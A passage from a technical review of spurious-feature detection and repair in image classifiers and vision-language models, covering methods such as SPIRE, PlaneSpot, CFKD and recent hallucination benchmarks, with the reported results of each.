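More seriously, the model may replace one bad clue with another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with composite images of city and country cars. In training, the background matched the car 95% of the time, as did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. An ordinary model lost about 15 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were.

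They then tried methods that use labels for the misleading cue. A method called DI eliminated the background gap when given labels for the background alone, but the object gap grew from 11 to 27 points. When given labels for both cues, DI reduced both gaps to about 2 points or less, though overall accuracy fell from 97.6% to 89.0%.

Alavi explains the effect with a simplified model in which the cues in an image add up like votes. Suppose the car has 3 votes, the background 2 and the nearby object 4. A country truck on a forest road beside a fire hydrant gets 5 votes for "country" and 4 for "city", so the classifier is right. If training removes the background's votes, the count becomes 3 to 4 and the classifier wrongly answers "city", because the background no longer offsets the hydrant.

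In this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as training covers more cues, though accuracy on other groups can. Covering every cue isn't always necessary. If training had removed the hydrant's 4 votes instead, the car's 3 votes would have outweighed the background's 2 in every image.

Alavi found the same effect with bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark were misleading cues. Training against the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst group. The losses can be much larger when many cues remain. In a network with eight planted cues, training against four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

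SPIRE's joint repair partly addresses this worry. When SPIRE retrains the frisbee detector, for example, it combines the edits for people and for dogs, which resembles the case where Li and colleagues had labels for both cues. But SPIRE calculates δ for each pair separately, and the edits interact because covering the frisbee in a photograph with a person and a dog changes the counts for both pairs. Balancing each pair also doesn't balance the combination of person and dog.

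Retraining only the last layer may limit a joint repair too. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer with labels for both cues, the 69-point loss fell only to 45 points. Alavi got much better results from the same method on the same images, with 86.9% accuracy on the worst group, so the details of the retraining evidently matter a lot. Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and combines the layers' outputs, because edits against one cue can interfere with edits against another. When both cues were misleading, this method reduced the loss to about 6 points.

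A bigger gap in the answer is that SPIRE doesn't repair pairs that scored below 40% in the audit, or cues that COCO doesn't annotate, such as the tennis court. A repaired detector might therefore do worse on a player holding a racket in a parking lot, because it relies less on the person to make up for the missing court. The gains on UnRel suggest that such losses don't dominate, but those gains are averages and could hide individual losses. Rerunning the audit on the repaired model would show whether any of the other 2,700 or so pairs had crossed the 40% threshold, but the paper reports the effects of the repair only for the original 29.

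## How far the method carries to other tasks, unannotated data and unsuspected errors

In every experiment so far, the classifier had to detect an object whose outline is annotated in COCO. In principle, SPIRE needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, a yes-or-no record of the suspicious feature, and some way to edit an image so that it moves from one split to another. Plumb and colleagues ran three experiments outside the original setting. The table gives AP before and after each repair, with the standard deviation of the change in parentheses. The second row shows ordinary SPIRE for comparison.

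| Experiment | AP on the original mix | AP on the balanced mix | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runway or street, SPIRE | 95.0 → 92.8 (1.6) | 48.9 → 83.2 (7.3) | −82.1% | −75.5% |
| Racket, SPIRE | 93.9 → 92.9 (0.4) | 79.9 → 80.5 (1.3) | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| Racket without outlines, SPIRE-R | 93.9 → 94.0 (0.6) | 79.9 → 81.0 (1.7) | −9.1% | −44.9% |
| Skin lesions, SPIRE-EM | 78.3 → 78.8 (4.9) | 71.0 → 76.4 (2.4) | −20.5% | −39.0% |

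### Another task: runways and streets

For a task other than detecting an object, Plumb and colleagues sorted COCO photographs by their captions, which gave them 1,134 training photographs of runways and 12,543 of streets. Covering every airplane in a runway photograph changed the classifier's prediction 50.7% of the time, close to the 53% in the gray-box comparison described earlier.

SPIRE's usual repair depends on edits that change the right answer, such as covering the racket. Covering an object can't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE uses a simpler rule here. It covers the airplanes in every photograph that has them, pastes an airplane into every photograph that doesn't, and trains on the originals and the edited copies together.

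Suppose 80 of 100 runway photographs and 10 of 1,000 street photographs contain airplanes. After editing, each photograph has one version with an airplane and one without, so airplanes appear in exactly half of each class. But 80 of the 90 images in which a gray box covers a removed airplane show runways, the same correlation that airplanes had before. Nearly all the pasted airplanes (990 of 1,010) are on streets. A model that could distinguish pasted airplanes from real ones could therefore keep using real ones as a sign of a runway.

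The runway model evidently did little of this, because its balanced AP on unedited photographs rose by 34 points. Feature Splitting, the best of the earlier methods, left balanced AP at 47.8.

### Photographs without outlines

SPIRE-R requires only a label saying whether each photograph contains a person, not the person's location. It edits the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. It trains a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether a person is present. To "remove" a person, it changes the numbers in small steps in the direction that lowers the predicted probability, until that probability is below 0.01%, and to "add" one it moves them in the opposite direction. TCAV, the method that helped the warned participants in the dog-breed study, uses a similar linear detector for a concept.

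SPIRE-R raised balanced AP by 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation across trials, and ordinary SPIRE and Feature Splitting came within about half a point of that gain. SPIRE-R avoids gray boxes, but it is harder to check because there is no edited photograph. The direction for "person" may also partly represent a tennis court or a sports crowd. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that the edit changes only the most obvious signal for a person, so the representation may still contain other signals.

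SPIRE-EM gets rough outlines from another program. The task is to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, and the model relies on brightly colored stickers in some of the photographs. The program divides each photograph into patches and groups them by average color into nine clusters. A person looks at a few examples from each cluster and marks which clusters are stickers. This found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of what it marked was correct. This labeling takes little work but depends on stickers having colors that skin doesn't.

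The 5.4-point gain in balanced AP is less reliable than it looks, because Plumb and colleagues measured it partly on edited images, which resemble those the model trained on. They used edited images because the dataset has too few malignant lesions with stickers. The hallucination gap doesn't have this problem, and it fell by 39% with no loss of AP on the original data. The method therefore probably reduced the model's reliance on the stickers, but by an uncertain amount.

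### Why the runway gain is so large

The paper doesn't explain why SPIRE gained 34 points on runways but only about one on COCO's objects. One reason is that the runway model had more to regain. Its AP was 46 points lower on the balanced mix than on the original one, and SPIRE recovered about three-quarters of that loss. The skin-lesion model had lost only 7 points, and SPIRE again recovered about three-quarters. But the size of the loss can't be the whole explanation, because SPIRE recovered at most 1.1 of the 14 points the racket model had lost.

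The rest is conjecture. Runways may be easier to recognize without airplanes than rackets are without people. Tarmac, painted lines and an open horizon fill much of the picture, and the only alternative is a street, which has its own recognizable features. If the network already represents runways well, retraining only has to give the runway features more weight, as with the waterbird network of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson.

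The editing rule may also help, because it balances the two classes exactly, while the rule for rare objects leaves them well short of balance. SPIRE-R also edits every image but gained little, which is evidence against this explanation, though editing a representation may not work as well as editing a photograph.

### When nobody suspects an object

All of these experiments start from a feature that someone has already named. Blindspot discovery tries to do without one, using only the model and a set of labeled images. It looks for blindspots, which are groups of images that share something a person can describe and on which the model does much worse than on other images. Photographs of rackets without people would be an example. Once a blindspot is found, someone still has to work out why the model fails on it.

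In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduce a method called PlaneSpot. It compresses the model's representation of each image in a class to two numbers, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the images by these three numbers. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, highest first.

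Nobody has a full list of a real model's blindspots, so it is hard to tell how many a method has missed. The same paper's benchmark, SpotCheck, avoids this problem by planting known blindspots, much as SMERF trained models to follow known rules. It generates images of simple shapes and trains networks to detect whether an image contains a square. It mislabels the training images in a chosen group, such as those with certain colors and textures. The resulting networks correctly classify about 99% of images outside the planted blindspots and almost none inside them.

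A cluster counts toward a blindspot if at least 80% of the cluster's images belong to that blindspot, and a blindspot counts as found if such clusters together cover at least 80% of its images. Across 100 networks with one to three blindspots each, PlaneSpot found 88% of the blindspots on average. Only 2% of the clusters it returned matched no blindspot.

The researchers then planted blindspots such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" in models trained on COCO. PlaneSpot found 48% of them, even though the researchers had lowered both thresholds to 50%. On COCO, the methods they tested generally did worse when a model had more blindspots, and all did worse when a blindspot was more specific. In the synthetic tests, many failures came from merging several blindspots into one.

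Real blindspots may be even harder to find. The racket model detects 41% of rackets in images without people, so its failure is much milder than the near-total failures in SpotCheck. The researchers say it is an open question whether planted blindspots resemble natural ones.

### From a group of images to a correct description

A discovery method returns a set of images, and someone has to say what they have in common. The same four researchers tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) with 15 computer-science students who had some machine-learning experience. Each student saw 12 groups of COCO photographs with the model's mistakes marked, and described where the model did badly. The groups came from PlaneSpot, from an earlier method called Domino, or from a random sample of errors.

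This produced 180 hypotheses. To check a hypothesis, the researchers collected other photographs that fit the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 such photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the class as a whole, and 51% met this threshold. The table shows these results alongside those for planted blindspots.

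| Source of the images | Planted blindspots found, synthetic | Planted blindspots found, COCO | Users' hypotheses correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 49% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 73% |
| Random errors | | | 35% |

The study was small, with 15 students looking at five types of object, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Still, PlaneSpot did better than Domino on the benchmarks and apparently worse with people, which supports the diagnostic view's distinction between meeting a technical objective and being useful.

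Participants also couldn't tell whether a description was correct from how well it fitted the photographs. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of such groups. This is probably because discovery methods select for errors. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method could return only the other 10%, and a user would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model fails on zebras with people. Participants also disagreed with each other, and only a quarter of the groups received equivalent descriptions from all three people who viewed them.

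A newer method, presented in *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), produces the descriptions automatically. The paper studies models like CLIP, which score how well an image matches a text. One program captions every image in a set, and another picks out the features mentioned. The method then compares how often each feature appears in the images the model ranks highest for a query and in the whole set. For the query "person", Asian women appeared 19 percentage points more often in one model's top-ranked face photographs than in the dataset as a whole.

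Inaccurate captions can still show whether a feature is more common in top-ranked images than in others. If the captioner mentions the feature in a share α of images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the measured difference in frequency is on average (α − β) times the true one, so its direction is right on average whenever α exceeds β. This assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on top-ranked and other images, which may not hold if the top-ranked ones are unusually clear.

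Parent and colleagues could also check 15 associations on a second dataset, and 14 had the same direction there. But their method compares different photographs, so something else about the top-ranked images could be responsible for the associations, as with the recall gap. Editing the images as SPIRE does would be a natural next test.

### Letting a generative model find the feature

Image generators can combine the search for spurious patterns with the editing of images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CFKD. A diffusion model changes a photograph until the classifier's answer flips, say from "not blond" to "blond". A teacher, who can be a person, then compares the two versions. If the hair is still dark and only the makeup has changed, the edit has revealed a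 spurious pattern that nobody had to suspect beforehand. The edited image joins the training set with its original label, the classifier is retrained, and the process repeats.

CFKD can also handle features that a gray box can't cover. One of its five datasets shows ovarian follicles from rats, where the class depends on layers of cells but larger follicles usually belong to one class. CFKD raised average accuracy over the four combinations of class and size from 65.9% to 83.9%. The best competing method reached 79.8%, although it was given labels showing which images contained the misleading feature. CFKD came first on three of the other datasets and second on the fourth, a cancer-detection task.

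In most of these results, the teacher is one a real user wouldn't have, a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Human teachers also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues tested them only on simple images of squares. The results also depend heavily on the generator. With one alternative generator, CFKD brought no improvement on either the squares or the cancer data.

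*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, edits a network's representation along one direction at a time, as SPIRE-R does, and then turns the result back into a picture. This is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier generator, and the teacher can judge a whole direction at once. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the method found an unsuspected reliance on railway tracks. The pictures showed that the feature was specifically a central view down a receding track, which would not have been clear from the label "tracks" alone. One round of repair raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors. This result comes from a single example, in which the classifier was already accurate.

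### Vision-language models

Many people now use general models that answer questions about images, and these models have no single label to rebalance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious patterns in such models by starting from their mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 benchmark questions wrong. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers generated 10 images with the feature and 10 without. They kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Combining blindspot discovery with SPIRE would give roughly the same sequence of finding errors, suspecting a pattern and testing it with edited images.

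None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where guessing would give 40.7%. They scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The low scores are partly due to the choice of questions, which had already fooled GPT-4o and probably tend to fool similar models. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the best model reached 51.5%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

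Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Training on the generated images helped much more. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on patterns it had not seen in training, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Part of what it learned may have been to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually right.

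The trade-off isn't always so severe. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that its baseline model wrongly identified an object as present in 56% to 65% of images that contained only the object's usual surroundings. Training the model to unlearn these associations reduced that rate to between 12% and 23%, and one version also did better on a general hallucination test. The training introduced new mistakes, mainly on small, distant or hidden objects, where the surroundings had been a useful clue.

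*Causal-HalBench* comes closer to SPIRE's own test. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced an object in a COCO photograph with one that rarely appears in such a scene, then asked models about another object in the photograph that had not been edited. Across 1,387 edited images, the nine models' accuracy on the unedited object fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points. These drops are far below the 40% or more for SPIRE's worst pairs, but they are averages over many pairs, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. The models also missed the new object in 7% to 29% of cases. Some of these errors may be due to imperfect painting. The researchers discarded poor images by hand, but they had no control edit to measure the effect of the painting.

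Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use a control. They paint out an object, leave its usual companions in place, and ask the model whether the object is there. They then subtract the model's error when asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Both questions involve the same traces of editing, so the effects of those traces should largely cancel out. This control answers the gray-box objection better than the 10% average in SPIRE's audit does.

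Among 18 open models, those that scored higher on the measure also more often reported absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, even after allowing for a general tendency to answer yes. How much a model relied on surroundings was a poor guide to how much it relied on misleading text in the image, so each feature needs its own test.

Mohammad and Younis registered their predictions in advance, then used the scores to choose a model for photographs where most questions were misleading. On two datasets other than COCO, the chosen model's error rate was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when they chose by ordinary accuracy. They had also predicted an improvement on COCO but didn't find one.
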